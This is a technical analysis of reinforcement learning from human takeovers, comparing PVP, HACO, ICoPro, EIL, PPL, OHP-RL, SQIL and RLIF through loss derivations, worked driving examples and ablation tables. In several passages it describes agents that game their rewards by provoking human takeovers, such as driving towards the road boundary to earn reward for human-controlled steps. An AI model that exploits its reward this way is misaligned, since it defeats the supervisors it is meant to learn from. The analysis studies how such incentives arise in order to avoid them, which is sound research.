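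If an implementation ignored the end of the episode and used the critic's estimate for the last observed state, the target might no longer be zero. Nearby labels would still be its only source of information about whether the drive had succeeded.

PVP relies on the person to make the distinction earlier. They are likely to take over before a crash, which gives the dangerous action a −1 and their own correction a +1. If they react too late, the crash itself adds nothing to the critic's training. This is not rare, since the main MetaDrive experiment averaged about 77 crashes in 40,000 training steps.

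Suppose the agent drives the last 30 seconds of a route without a takeover and reaches the destination. The final step has a target of zero, and over many updates the TD loss pulls the values along the whole stretch towards zero unless similar states have labels. A stretch that ends in a takeover can get much higher values. The agent learns to reach the destination because the person's actions lead there, and the critic assigns no extra value to arriving.

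### Equal sampling from the two buffers

As the agent improves, the person intervenes less, so the agent buffer grows faster than the human buffer. If training sampled uniformly from a single combined buffer, human steps would make up a shrinking share of each batch. PVP keeps that share at half by sampling equally from the two buffers, as IWR does with its balanced batches for imitation learning.

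The table shows how much this changes the batches by the end of training if the buffers keep every step. The step counts and batch sizes are from Peng and colleagues.

| Experiment | Human steps / all steps | Human steps per batch, uniform | Human steps per batch, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, keyboard | 14,600 / 40,000 | 37 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| MetaDrive, gamepad | 7,400 / 40,000 | 19 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
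| CARLA, wheel | 6,600 / 24,000 | 35 of 128 | 64 of 128 |
| GTA V, keyboard | 1,200 / 20,000 | 6 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

In GTA V, balancing increases the human share about eightfold. With the MetaDrive keyboard, it adds only about a third.

Balancing is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned because later updates change the same weights. Peng and colleagues had seen this in HACO, which samples agent and human steps from one buffer. In their example, a person shows the agent how to accelerate from a standstill at the start of an episode, but this takes only a moment, so few steps in the buffer contain it. After many updates on other driving, the agent sometimes fails to accelerate, even though the person has shown it how several times.

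The reward-free loss probably makes forgetting worse. An ordinary RL agent still gets rewards from its own steps, but PVP's agent steps have no labels, and many have targets close to zero. If a batch contains too many agent steps, they can pull the values that the human steps had raised back toward zero.

Equal sampling gives human steps half of each batch, but it doesn't favour the rare ones among them, so a two-second acceleration is drawn no more often than any other two seconds of human driving. When there are few human steps, it also repeats each one many times. In GTA V, 20,000 updates with 50 human steps each would draw each of the 1,200 human steps more than 800 times on average, compared with about 53 times for an agent step. The critic may then fit accidental details of those demonstrations.

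### What happens without spreading or balancing

Peng and colleagues tested the TD loss by setting it to zero in the MetaDrive keyboard experiment. A person again trained the agent for about 40,000 steps, and the agent then drove alone in 50 scenes it had not seen in training. It reached the destination in 22.0 per cent of runs, compared with 85.7 per cent for full PVP. The amount of human driving was similar, at 13,500 and 14,600 steps, so a lack of labels is unlikely to explain the difference.

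Without TD learning to spread the fixed labels, the agent could still drive to some extent. Its average return was 252, about 71 per cent of full PVP's 354, and most of that return comes from forward progress. It seems to have covered long stretches of road but failed somewhere along most routes. Its success rate was also below the 46.5 per cent of IWR, a weighted imitation method with no value function.

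The result shows that the TD loss matters, but not that it helps by spreading labels. The loss also trains the critic on the agent's own steps and pulls many of their values towards zero. This may stop the critic from giving high values to actions that nobody has tried, such as full left lock. Setting γ to 0 would separate the two explanations, because the TD loss would become Q(s, a)², which still pulls values towards zero but spreads no labels. Peng and colleagues do not report such a run.

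They tested the buffers in CARLA, with these results:

| Version | Human steps | Route completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PVP | 6,600 | 92% | 73% |
| Without balanced sampling | 2,800 | 62% | 33% |
| Without the agent buffer | 4,200 | 71% | 33% |

Without the agent buffer, the TD loss still applies to the human's steps, so values spread within a takeover but not to the agent's driving before it. The transition from s1 to s2 would never be used in training. The drop in success suggests that the agent's unlabelled steps are useful, even though their values can be questionable.

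The CARLA comparisons are weaker evidence than the MetaDrive one because the amount of human data also changed. The version without balanced sampling had less than half as many human steps as full PVP, so some of its poor performance may come from having fewer labels. Peng and colleagues do not explain why the person drove less with a worse agent. Separating the two effects would require training both versions on the same log, as Mandlekar and colleagues did for IWR.

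The CARLA results are also noisy. Peng and colleagues give a standard deviation for full PVP but none for the reduced versions, which suggests that they ran each reduced version once. The reduced versions' success rates are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, so each may be based on only 15 test drives. Five successes in 15 drives would be compatible with a true rate of about 15 to 58 per cent. In both simulators, the reported figures come from the best checkpoint, which probably inflates the results for every version. The MetaDrive gap of 64 percentage points is much harder to attribute to chance, although the version without TD learning appears to have been run only once there too.

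## Ranking the two actions instead of fixing their values

An override shows that a person preferred one action to another, but it doesn't determine the values of +1 and −1 that PVP assigns to them. HACO, PVP's predecessor, uses only the order of the two actions. Later methods also rank the actions, but differ in how large a gap training can create between their values.

### HACO's linear loss

On every overridden step, Li and colleagues minimize

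Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h).

HACO's loss falls when the value of the human action rises or the value of the overridden action drops. Its slope is −1 with respect to the human action's value and +1 with respect to the overridden action's value, whatever those values are, so the correction stays the same size. PVP's correction shrinks as each value approaches its target.

This example reuses state s2 of the driving log, with the starting values and step size from the PVP example and no TD loss.

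| Updates | HACO: Q(s2, a_h) | HACO: Q(s2, a_n) | HACO: gap | PVP: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.10 | −0.70 | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 10.10 | −9.70 | 19.80 | 2.00 |

The two methods behave similarly for the first ten updates. After that, PVP's gap settles at 2, while HACO's keeps growing by 0.2 per update because the ranking term doesn't bound it.

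The linear loss handles near-identical pairs better than PVP. If the agent proposes exactly what the person does, the two halves of the loss cancel and the critic's estimate doesn't change, whereas PVP would pull it towards zero. At s3, where the two steering angles differ by only 0.05, a smooth critic responds to both in nearly the same way, so the upward and downward pushes almost cancel.

HACO spreads values with a TD loss whose target is

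y = γ E[Q̂(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)].

HACO's update uses no environment reward, but it includes an entropy bonus, weighted by α, that is larger when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. Li and colleagues include the bonus so that the agent explores the situations people allow. Otherwise the agent would rarely reach states with high values, and those values would not spread back to earlier steps. The bonus acts like a small reward for variety, so HACO's values do not come from human preferences alone. If it averages 0.01 per step, it adds up to a value of 0.99 over a long drive, about as much as a human label in PVP.

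The TD loss partly limits the ranking term. On an overridden step, the human's action is executed, so the critic's loss for that action is (Q(s, a_h) − y)² − Q(s, a_h), which is smallest when Q(s, a_h) = y + 0.5. An ordinary TD learner would fit the same value if every step of human driving earned a reward of 0.5.

These implicit rewards accumulate over a takeover. Suppose a takeover lasts 50 steps (five seconds), the policy has learned to copy the human, and the state after the takeover has a value of 0. Ignoring the entropy bonus, the first human action then gets a value of about 20. With longer takeovers, this value would approach 50. In PVP, the total stays below 1 because the effective discount factor is much lower on overridden steps. HACO's high values for human driving give the agent a reason to provoke takeovers, so Li and colleagues add a separate intervention cost to discourage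 this.

The overridden action has no TD target, so the TD loss doesn't directly keep its value from falling. The value keeps dropping for as long as training samples the pair, unless the critic's estimates for similar actions that were executed prevent it.

### PVP as a ranking loss with a penalty

Peng and colleagues show how closely the two methods are related by multiplying out PVP's label loss:

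(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)² = 2(Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)) + Q(s, a_n)² + Q(s, a_h)² + 2.

The first term on the right is twice HACO's ranking term. The squared terms penalize large values, which is known as L2 regularization, and the constant 2 has no effect on training. With the starting values at s2, the four terms are 0.4, 0.09, 0.01 and 2, which sum to 2.50, the same as the original loss.

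The penalty creates the targets. If its two squared terms have weight λ, the loss is lowest when the human action has a value of 1/λ and the overridden action has a value of −1/λ. PVP uses λ = 1, so its targets are +1 and −1. A weight of 0.1 would move them to +10 and −10. With a weight of 0 there would be no targets, and the loss would push the two values apart with a constant gradient, as in HACO.

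Both papers connect the linear term to conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed data set without trying actions itself. A policy that maximizes Q tends to pick actions whose values the critic has overestimated. An online agent would execute such an action and get a lower return than predicted, but an offline agent never does, so the error remains and spreads through the TD targets. CQL counters this by lowering the values of actions the policy favours and raising the values of actions in the data. In HACO and PVP, the human action takes the place of the action in the data, and the agent's rejected proposal takes the place of the action the policy favours.

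The analogy is limited because CQL normally trains with a reward, which ties the values to actual returns and so works against the constant push. Peng and colleagues point out that a reward-free critic lacks this constraint, and they see the L2 penalty as a replacement for it. Another difference is that CQL lowers an action's value because the data contain too little evidence for it, whereas an override is evidence against the action.

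### The test in CARLA

Peng and colleagues tested the penalty by replacing PVP's squared targets with the CQL loss and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The table includes HACO's results from the same CARLA experiments.

| Version | Human steps | Route completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP, squared targets | 6,600 | 92% | 73% (± 8) |
| PVP, CQL loss | 8,000 | 62% | 26.6% |
| HACO | 4,800 | 52% | 40% |

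They attribute this to the lack of a bound, which lets the critic keep raising the values of people's extreme control inputs, so the policy quickly learns to copy them. They also plot the learned values, which are much larger under the CQL loss. With that loss, the values of executed actions and of the agent's proposals are hard to tell apart, while PVP keeps a clear margin between them.

That second observation is odd, because the linear term only widens the gap between the two actions. The TD loss may be responsible. If values climb to 20 or more during a takeover, differences between states could be much larger than the difference between two actions in the same state.

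Another possible explanation for the low success rate is the implicit reward. With the factor of 2 from the expansion, the best fit for a human action is y + 1, as if each step of human driving earned a reward of 1. In Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment, the agent learned to provoke takeovers when given that reward. The match isn't exact, because the linear loss also lowers the value of the action that triggers the takeover. But the CQL version used more human driving than full PVP and did worse than HACO, which penalizes takeovers. Both results fit this explanation, though neither is strong evidence for it.

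The extra human steps rule out a shortage of labels as the cause, though a shortage could explain some of the other CARLA ablations. Chance is harder to rule out, because Peng and colleagues probably trained this version only once too, and tested it on about 15 drives. Four successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 52 per cent. The whole range is below 73 per cent, but it accounts only for chance in the test drives, not for differences between training runs or in how the person drove that day.

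The comparison is decent evidence that PVP needs its squared terms, at least in CARLA. It doesn't show whether the bound itself makes the difference, because removing the squares also removes the neutral point at zero and changes the balance between the labels and the TD loss. Peng and colleagues don't report training with several values of λ between 0 and 1 or clipping the values under the CQL loss, either of which would help separate these effects.

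### Stopping at a margin

A margin loss also ranks the actions, but it stops once the human action leads by a set amount C. For a state s with human action a_h, it is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + ℓ(a_h, a)] − Q(s, a_h),

where ℓ is 0 if a is the human action and C otherwise. Every rival gets a head start of C, and the loss measures how far the human action falls short of the strongest one.

Suppose the car can only steer left, straight or right, with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The person steers left, and the head start C is 0.5. Adding C gives straight a score of 0.7 and right a score of 0.8, so the loss is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The update raises the value of left and lowers the value of right. Once right has fallen to the level of straight, the updates lower straight too. Training stops when left leads both by 0.5, for example at values of 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15.

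This loss can be computed without knowing which action the agent proposed. It lowers the value of whichever action, other than the human's, currently has the highest estimate. That can include untried actions, which PVP's label loss doesn't constrain. However, the algorithm has to find the maximum over all actions, which is easy with three choices but not with continuous steering.

Adding 10 to every value doesn't change the loss, so the loss can be combined with an environment reward of any size. The designer still has to choose the margin C, however, and a margin of 0.5 has little effect if ordinary actions differ in value by 100.

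The idea is older than the override methods. In 2018, Hester and colleagues used a margin loss in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (DQfD), which combines recorded demonstrations with environment rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* cites versions going back to 2013.

### ICoPro

That paper's own method, ICoPro, uses the margin loss with corrections from a person. The agent also receives an imperfect proxy reward, such as a penalty for crashing. The person reviews recorded segments of the agent's behaviour rather than taking control, picks a state where it acted badly and names a better action. The data therefore include a next state for the agent's action but not for the human's, which is the reverse of the gap that shaped PVP.

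ICoPro repeats three phases:

1. In data collection, the agent acts in the environment, and the person corrects a sample of its behaviour. At most 1 per cent of the steps get a correction.
2. In finetuning, the algorithm trains the critic on all the corrections so far, using only the margin loss. It stops when the critic's preferred action matches the person's in a preset share of the labelled states.
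3. In propagation, it adds TD losses with the proxy reward, which spread the corrected values to other states. One looks a single step ahead and the other several steps, so that the corrections spread faster. The margin loss stays on, so the critic does not forget the corrections.

The propagation phase also uses pseudo-labels. In each state without a correction, the algorithm treats the action that the target network scores highest as if a person had recommended it. The target network stays fixed for a whole pass through the data, so the pseudo-labels keep the new policy close to the old one. They also multiply the training signal from a small number of corrections. But they can entrench the agent's mistakes, since an uncorrected bad action counts as a recommendation until the target network changes or a person notices.

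Most of the experiments used simulated labellers, which were agents previously trained with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. With the larger of two label budgets, ICoPro had the highest average score in six of seven Atari games, and in the seventh, *Alien*, it was level with plain imitation. Three of the games give an idea of the differences:

| Method | *Seaquest* | *Boxing* | *Hero* |
|---|---|---|---|
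| Simulated labeller | 1,072 | 66.1 | 26,866 |
| ICoPro | 1,275 | 61.5 | 23,344 |
| ICoPro without pseudo-labels | 1,214 | 48.2 | 17,805 |
| Adapted DQfD | 1,155 | 41.7 | 17,814 |
| Rainbow, proxy reward only | 707 | 2.0 | 19,414 |
| Adapted PVP, no reward | 636 | 7.8 | 8,503 |
| Adapted PVP with proxy reward | 771 | 13.4 | 7,729 |

The pseudo-labels seem to help most in the harder games. Removing them made little difference in a simpler highway simulation. Corrections also did not always lead to higher scores. In *Hero*, ICoPro scored 17,863 with the smaller budget, while Rainbow scored 19,414 without any corrections.

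The paper attributes PVP's poor scores to its fixed targets, which can't adapt to rewards of different sizes. This agrees with the scale mismatch discussed earlier, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the version without a reward also did badly. The adaptation also puts PVP at a disadvantage, because the environment executes the agent's rejected action, unlike in a real takeover. That action therefore has a TD target as well as its label of −1, and the two may conflict. These results are a fair test of the margin loss for sparse, after-the-fact corrections, but much weaker evidence about live overrides.

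A small study with real people used fewer than 500 corrections per task. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the proxy reward doesn't properly credit rescuing divers. The agent trained with human corrections rescued 3.2 divers per episode, compared with 1.9 for the simulated labeller and 2.1 for an agent that only imitated the same corrections.

### Thresholds on a learned score

Most of these methods learn nothing directly from the steps that a person let pass. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which Spencer and colleagues published in 2020, turns them into constraints. Its Q is a cost, so lower is better, and a threshold B separates acceptable actions from bad ones:

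- An action the person let pass should have Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- An action shortly before a takeover should have Q(s, a) > B.
- A human action should have a lower cost than every other action in the same state.

The person supplies no numbers. The timing of the takeover decides which side of the threshold an action belongs on, and B itself only shifts the scale, so Spencer and colleagues set it to 0. To train the score, they replace each constraint with a hinge loss, which is zero when the constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation when it doesn't:

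- max(0, Q(s, a) − B) for acceptable actions,
- max(0, B − Q(s, a)) for bad ones,
- the sum over all other actions a′ of max(0, Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a′)) for human actions.

If the designer marks one step before each takeover as bad, then under EIL a0 in the driving log should have a cost of at most 0, and a1 should have a cost above 0. This penalizes a1 directly, whereas PVP can give it a value of +0.99. EIL treats the overridden action at s2 like any other alternative, requiring only that its cost be higher than the human action's.

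As written, all three hinge losses are zero if every action has a cost of exactly 0, even though the score then can't rank the actions. The original constraints rule this out with strict inequalities, but the hinge losses don't penalize ties. Requiring a small margin would fix this.

EIL's score is also not a value function in the usual sense. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain in the longer journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning*, that the score need not satisfy the Bellman equation because there is no reward. EIL has no TD loss, so blame reaches earlier steps only if the designer marks them. In their experiments, they marked the last 15 steps. Their small robot car chose among 64 planned paths, each also 15 steps long, so each action already included some of the future that a value function would have to predict.

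On a sharp right turn with a human supervisor, EIL needed 311 steps of human driving before the car stopped colliding, and HG-DAgger needed 223. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved along the corridor, with a steering jerkiness of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the person. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger's training data, which consist largely of abrupt recoveries. EIL also learns from the smooth stretches where the person did not intervene.

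It's unclear how well the approach works with a larger set of actions. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* reports that EIL had a success rate of 1 per cent after 10,000 steps in a later MetaDrive test with a human supervisor and continuous controls. That may be because EIL lacks TD learning, or because it is poorly suited to continuous steering.

### Applying the preference to the policy

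One can also skip the critic and train the policy to prefer the human action. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), the method in that paper, does this with a loss from the training of language models:

−log σ(β log π(a_h | s) − β log π(a_n | s)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss is small when the policy gives the human action a much higher probability than the overridden one. The push to widen that gap weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero. With the paper's β of 0.1, it weakens so slowly that it's still at half its initial strength when the policy favours the human action by a factor of about 59,000.

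PPL therefore adds an imitation loss on the human's actions to keep the policy from drifting. In MetaDrive tests with a trained driving policy standing in for the human, PPL succeeded in 81 per cent of runs, compared with 42 per cent for the imitation loss alone and 4 per cent for the preference loss alone.

The researchers also tried other preference losses, which differ in when they stop pushing the two actions' log-probabilities apart. IPO pulls the gap between them towards a fixed size, much as PVP fixes the gap between two values, and it reached 35 per cent. SLiC-HF stops at a margin and reached 32 per cent. DPO's push fades gradually, like that of PPL's own loss, and it reached 80 per cent, though it needed a reference policy trained on 10,000 expert steps. A firm stopping point isn't always an advantage, then. However, these losses act on probabilities rather than values, and IPO and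 SLiC-HF might have done better with a different gap or margin.

PPL has no TD loss. Instead, it applies each correction to predicted future states as well. In MetaDrive, it worked best with four predicted steps. With fewer steps, the training data cover too little of the danger ahead, but the person's correction may no longer suit the predicted state if there are more.

With a real human supervisor, PPL reached 76 per cent after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them human. PVP reached 46 per cent with 4,900 human steps. A method can therefore learn quickly from overrides without a value function. But 10,000 steps is a quarter of the training in PVP's own MetaDrive experiment, so the comparison measures learning speed rather than final skill. PPL's supervisor also sees the agent's predicted path on the screen, which may improve the timing of the takeovers as well as the training.

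Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, combine a preference loss on the actor with an ordinary critic. The critic learns from a task reward of 1 for success, so this method is not reward-free either. For an action a drawn from the current policy, the preference loss is

g(s) · (‖a − a_h‖ − ‖a − a_n‖),

where ‖·‖ is the distance between two actions and g is a learned gate between 0 and 1. The loss moves the policy towards the human action and away from the rejected one.

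The loss is bounded because the difference between the distances is never larger than the distance between a_h and a_n. For steering alone at s2, where the person chose −0.6 and the agent 0.6, the difference falls steadily as the policy moves from 0.6 to −0.6, then stays at −1.2 all the way to full left lock. The loss therefore neither pushes the policy to steer further left than the human did nor brings it back if it does. The loss is also flat to the right of 0.6, so if the agent steers at 0.9, further right than the rejected action, the loss doesn't push it back. With the six-dimensional actions of Mo and colleagues' robot arm, the loss is flat only when the policy's action lies on the line through a_h and a_n, outside the segment between them.

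The gate adjusts the strength of the preference. On overridden steps, its target is σ(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a)), so the person's choice counts for more when the critic also prefers it. On steps without an override, training pushes the gate towards 0. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the entropy bonus is left out, the two values can differ by at most 1. The target on overridden steps then stays between 0.27 and 0.73, so the critic can weaken a human preference but not remove it.

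On a real robot arm, OHP-RL succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts at pressing a bell, 70 per cent at pushing a ball and 68 per cent at moving a sandbag. HACO succeeded in 0, 6 and 4 per cent, and a modified PVP in 100, 32 and 34 per cent. Mo and colleagues had lowered PVP's target for the human action to 0.1 and applied it only to the first step of each takeover, to avoid distorting a critic trained on success rewards. The comparison therefore doesn't test reward-free PVP. They conclude that passing preferences through the critic alone is not enough. Without the actor's reinforcement learning objective, OHP-RL's success at pressing the bell fell to 34 per cent, so the preference loss was not enough on its own either.

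### When the human action is not the better one

All of these losses assume that the human action should rank above the agent's. *Q-OIL* tested this assumption with eight people supervising a simulated robot. The human action was better in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, according to reference value functions. Robot manipulation may be harder to correct than driving, but a method that relies on the order of each pair is still likely to train on many pairs ranked the wrong way round.

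The losses respond differently to conflicting pairs. Suppose that in one state the person corrects right to left 60 per cent of the time and left to right 40 per cent of the time. Ignoring all other loss terms:

- PVP's labels average 0.2 for left and −0.2 for right, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.4.
- HACO's pushes partly cancel. The gap grows at a fifth of the usual speed, but still without limit.
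- A margin loss gives left its full lead of C, as if the person had always chosen it.
- PPL's preference loss settles where the policy favours left by a factor of about 58.

All four losses rank the majority choice first. Under PVP's and PPL's losses, the size of the preference also reflects how divided the evidence was. The margin loss hides this disagreement, and HACO's loss only delays the growth of the gap between the two actions' values.

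### The losses side by side

The table covers only the losses that use the person's corrections. TD, imitation and task-reward losses can change the values or the policy further.

| Method | What is bounded | When the gradient stops | What non-intervention means |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | Both values, softly, at +1 and −1 | When each value reaches its target | No label; the value comes from later steps |
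| HACO | Nothing | Never | No label; the value comes from later steps and the entropy bonus |
| ICoPro | The lead that the loss demands, C | When the human action leads every other by C | The target network's preferred action becomes a pseudo-label |
| EIL | Nothing; each score only has to be on the correct side of B | When every constraint holds, ties included | The action was good enough, unless a takeover soon followed |
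| PPL | Nothing | Never completely; it fades as the policy's preference grows | The step plays no part in training |
| OHP-RL | The size of the loss, by the distance between the two actions | When the policy's action reaches the human's, or lies beyond either action on the line through both | The gate moves towards 0, which weakens the preference in similar states |

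## Turning the override into a reward or a cost

PVP and the ranking losses set the critic's values directly. Another approach turns each override into a reward, or into a cost (a reward with its sign reversed), and learns the values with ordinary reinforcement learning. The obvious scheme gives +1 for every human action and −1 for every overridden action. Peng and colleagues considered this scheme as an alternative to PVP and found two problems with it.

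The algorithm can't use the −1, because TD learning needs a next state and the overridden action has none. That leaves a reward of 1 for each human-controlled step and 0 for every other step.

The other fault of this reward is that the agent can earn it by losing control. With γ = 0.99, a takeover of 50 steps is worth about 39.5 at its start, while a faultless drive without a takeover earns 0. In the driving log, the person steers for two steps. Once the policy copies the human at s2 and s3, a1 gets a value of 0.99 × (1 + 0.99) = 1.97, assuming no later rewards. An action that kept the car in its lane would get 0. Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment failed even with more human driving, and they blame this incentive.

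The agent also loses reward by improving. If it learns to steer left at s2 by itself, the person lets it drive, and the agent earns 0 for the same action that earned +1 when the person did it.

### Constant rewards for recorded demonstrations

Constant rewards can work when the agent can't influence which steps receive them. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives +1 to every step of an expert's demonstrations and 0 to every step the agent takes. It loads the demonstrations into the replay buffer before training and draws half of each batch from them. Because the algorithm replays these recorded steps, the agent can learn from their rewards without reaching the demonstrated states itself. TD learning then raises the value of actions that lead back towards those states. Behavioural cloning copies actions one step at a time and doesn't train the agent to return to them.

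One SQIL experiment tests this in a car-racing game. The demonstrations start with the car parallel to the track, but the agent starts at a right angle to it, a position the expert never showed. Across this game, three Atari games and three simulated control tasks, SQIL generally did better than behavioural cloning and was competitive with GAIL, which has to learn its reward function by adversarial training.

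SQIL's reward also shrinks as the agent improves, because the agent's expert-like steps enter the buffer with a reward of 0. If an action appears equally often in both halves of the batch and the next state has a discounted value of y, the critic's targets are 1 + y and y, and its best fit is y + 0.5. Equal sampling keeps the effective reward at 0.5 or more instead of letting it fall towards zero. Reddy and colleagues find that the decay does no harm if training stops once the loss has settled.

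The SQIL paper shows that SQIL is close to behavioural cloning with an added penalty on the squared TD error, computed with the reward set to zero. The gradient of SQIL's loss is proportional to the gradient of this penalised cloning loss, apart from a term for the value of the starting state. In PVP, the label loss plays the role of the cloning loss, and the TD loss plays the role of the penalty.

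In the takeover set-up, an agent can obtain more demonstrations by driving badly, which an agent trained with SQIL can't do. The human-controlled steps also start where the agent got into trouble, so an agent that seeks out demonstrated states may head for the edge of the road.

*Q-OIL* describes the same problem in a method that adds a bonus b for human steps to a task reward. In a toy experiment on a 20-by-20 grid, an ordinary critic spread the bonus to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck on the way to the goal. The remedy is to train two critics. A task critic Q_TD learns from the task reward alone, and an optimistic critic, which trains the actor, uses the target

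r + b + γ Q_TD(s′, a′) on human steps.

In the two-critic version, the bonus raises the value of the human action but doesn't propagate to earlier actions. With b = 0.1, a single critic would add about 0.20 of bonus to the value of a1 in the driving log, while the two-critic version adds none. In simulated manipulation tasks with a synthetic supervisor, the two-critic version's success was stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, while the single critic did worse as the bonus grew.

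This remedy doesn't work in reward-free training. Without r, the task critic is zero everywhere, so the optimistic critic assigns b to the human action and nothing to any earlier step, which amounts to imitating the human one step at a time. To spread credit from human actions to earlier steps, a reward-free method has to discourage takeovers in some other way.

### HACO's intervention cost

HACO does so with a cost and a second value function. On the first step of a takeover, Li and colleagues charge the agent

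C(s, a_n) = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (‖a_n‖ ‖a_h‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, treated as vectors. The cost is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. At s2, the agent proposes (0.6, 0.8) and the person executes (−0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28, so the cost is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. The two actions at s3 are so similar that their cost would be below 0.001, but HACO doesn't apply it because the takeover has already begun.

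The intervention value function adds up these costs over time:

Q_int(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ E[Q_int(s′, a′)].

HACO's actor maximizes the proxy value Q plus an entropy bonus minus the cost value Q_int. While the agent still steers right at s2, Q_int is about 0.71 for both a1 and a0, so the cost reaches the actions that led to the takeover. The proxy value may reward those same actions, and the actor responds to the difference between the two values.

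The cost is assigned to a_n, but the next state in the log, s′, results from a_h. This mismatch is less harmful here than it would be for an ordinary value function, because Q_int estimates how much intervention will follow under supervision. In that setting, proposing a_n does lead to s′, since the person steps in and takes a_h instead.

The cosine ignores the lengths of the action vectors. If the agent brakes gently with (0, −0.1) and the person brakes hard with (0, −1), the cost is 0, even if the difference would decide whether the car crashes. Slight throttle, (0, 0.05), and slight braking, (0, −0.05), are nearly the same action, but the cost is 2, the maximum. When the car coasts straight ahead with (0, 0), the formula divides by zero, so the code needs a special rule.

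Li and colleagues chose the cosine because people react late. By the time the person takes over, the agent may already be proposing the right action, and a constant cost of 1 would punish it in full. They tested this choice, and the cost as a whole, in MetaDrive with a person at a steering wheel:

| Version | Training runs | Test return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HACO | 3 | 349 | 83% (± 4) |
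| Person intervenes less often, for longer | 1 | 220 | 40% |
| Constant cost of 1 | 1 | 23 | 0% |
| No intervention cost | 1 | 85 | 0% |

Without the cost, the agent drove straight towards the boundary of the road, as it would if it had learned to provoke takeovers, but nobody was there to take over during the test. With the constant cost, the agent never left its starting point.

These percentages need caution because each comes from a single run. When Peng and colleagues later ran full HACO once in MetaDrive, with a keyboard and 40,000 steps, it succeeded only 14 per cent of the time, so HACO can have a bad run even with the cosine cost in place. The way the two agents failed is more informative than the zeros, particularly the drive towards the boundary, which is the behaviour we would expect from the incentive.

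It's also unclear why such a small cost is enough. By the earlier estimate, HACO's proxy value can reach about 20 at the start of a five-second takeover, but the cost of the takeover is at most 2. Perhaps the cost matters mainly early in training, when the proxy values are still small.

The result for longer takeovers may come from penalizing only the first step, since a person who intervenes rarely and drives for a long time triggers few penalties. But intervening this way also changes the demonstrations, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

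### RLIF's penalty for the step before

In RLIF, Luo and colleagues assign a reward of −1 to the last transition before a takeover and 0 to every other transition, including the human's own. If the person takes over at step t, the penalized transition is (s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, s_t). This scheme avoids both faults of the obvious one, since the penalized transition has a next state and the agent can't gain reward by provoking a takeover.

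This reward does not favour copying the person. The safety driver's last-second braking gets 0, and the driving that made it necessary gets −1. The agent can therefore become better than its supervisor. RLIF requires only that the person intervene more often when the agent is doing worse, but late or inconsistent interventions can fail to meet this requirement.

RLIF changes only the rewards in the data, so it can run on any suitable off-policy algorithm. Luo and colleagues use RLPD, an actor-critic method that learns from old and new data together. RLPD trains several critics, normalizes their activations and makes many updates for each step in the environment.

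The designer can also spread the penalty over several steps by hand. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) subtracts λρ^i from the reward of the transition i steps before the last autonomous one, where ρ is below 1. With λ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and a window of two steps, the reward for a1 would fall by 1 and the reward for a0 by 0.5. The penalty is smaller for earlier actions because they are less certain to have contributed to the takeover.

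Their robots also receive a task reward for success, which too many penalties could outweigh, so they penalize only the first K takeovers in each episode. A reward-free method couldn't use this cap safely, because after the Kth takeover the agent would have no reason to avoid more. In tests on a real robot arm, Iavorskaia and colleagues found that the penalties made training substantially more efficient and that directly imitating the corrections was critical to performance.

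The driving log shows how differently these schemes assign blame. The figures assume that no further takeovers follow.

| Scheme | a1 at s1, executed | Right turn at s2, overridden |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for human steps | No reward, but a value of up to 1.97 | No target |
| HACO's intervention cost | No charge, but inherits a cost of about 0.71 | Cost of 0.72 |
| RLIF | Reward of −1 | No target |
| PVP | No label; its value can rise to about +0.99 | Target value of −1 |

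RLIF does nearly the opposite of PVP here. It gives a1 a value of −1 and a0 a value of −0.99, so it ranks a1 below an action that would have kept the car in its lane. But the log contains only the human's left turn at s2, with a reward of 0, so RLIF has no direct evidence against steering right there, and the network extrapolates the value of a right turn. RLIF therefore trains the agent more to avoid s2 than to recover from it.

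The person's reaction time determines whether RLIF assigns the −1 to the correct action. If they stop the right turn before it happens, the −1 goes to the step before the mistake, but if they react one step later, the car has already turned and the −1 goes to the turn itself.

### Simulated supervisors

For most of their experiments, Luo and colleagues simulate the supervisor. It has an expert policy π_exp, which supplies the corrections, and a separate reference value function Q_ref, which judges the agent π. The supervisor intervenes with probability β when

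Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ,

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. They typically set β to 0.95. The separation lets them model someone who recognizes bad driving but drives badly too. For comparison, a second simulated supervisor intervenes at random moments.

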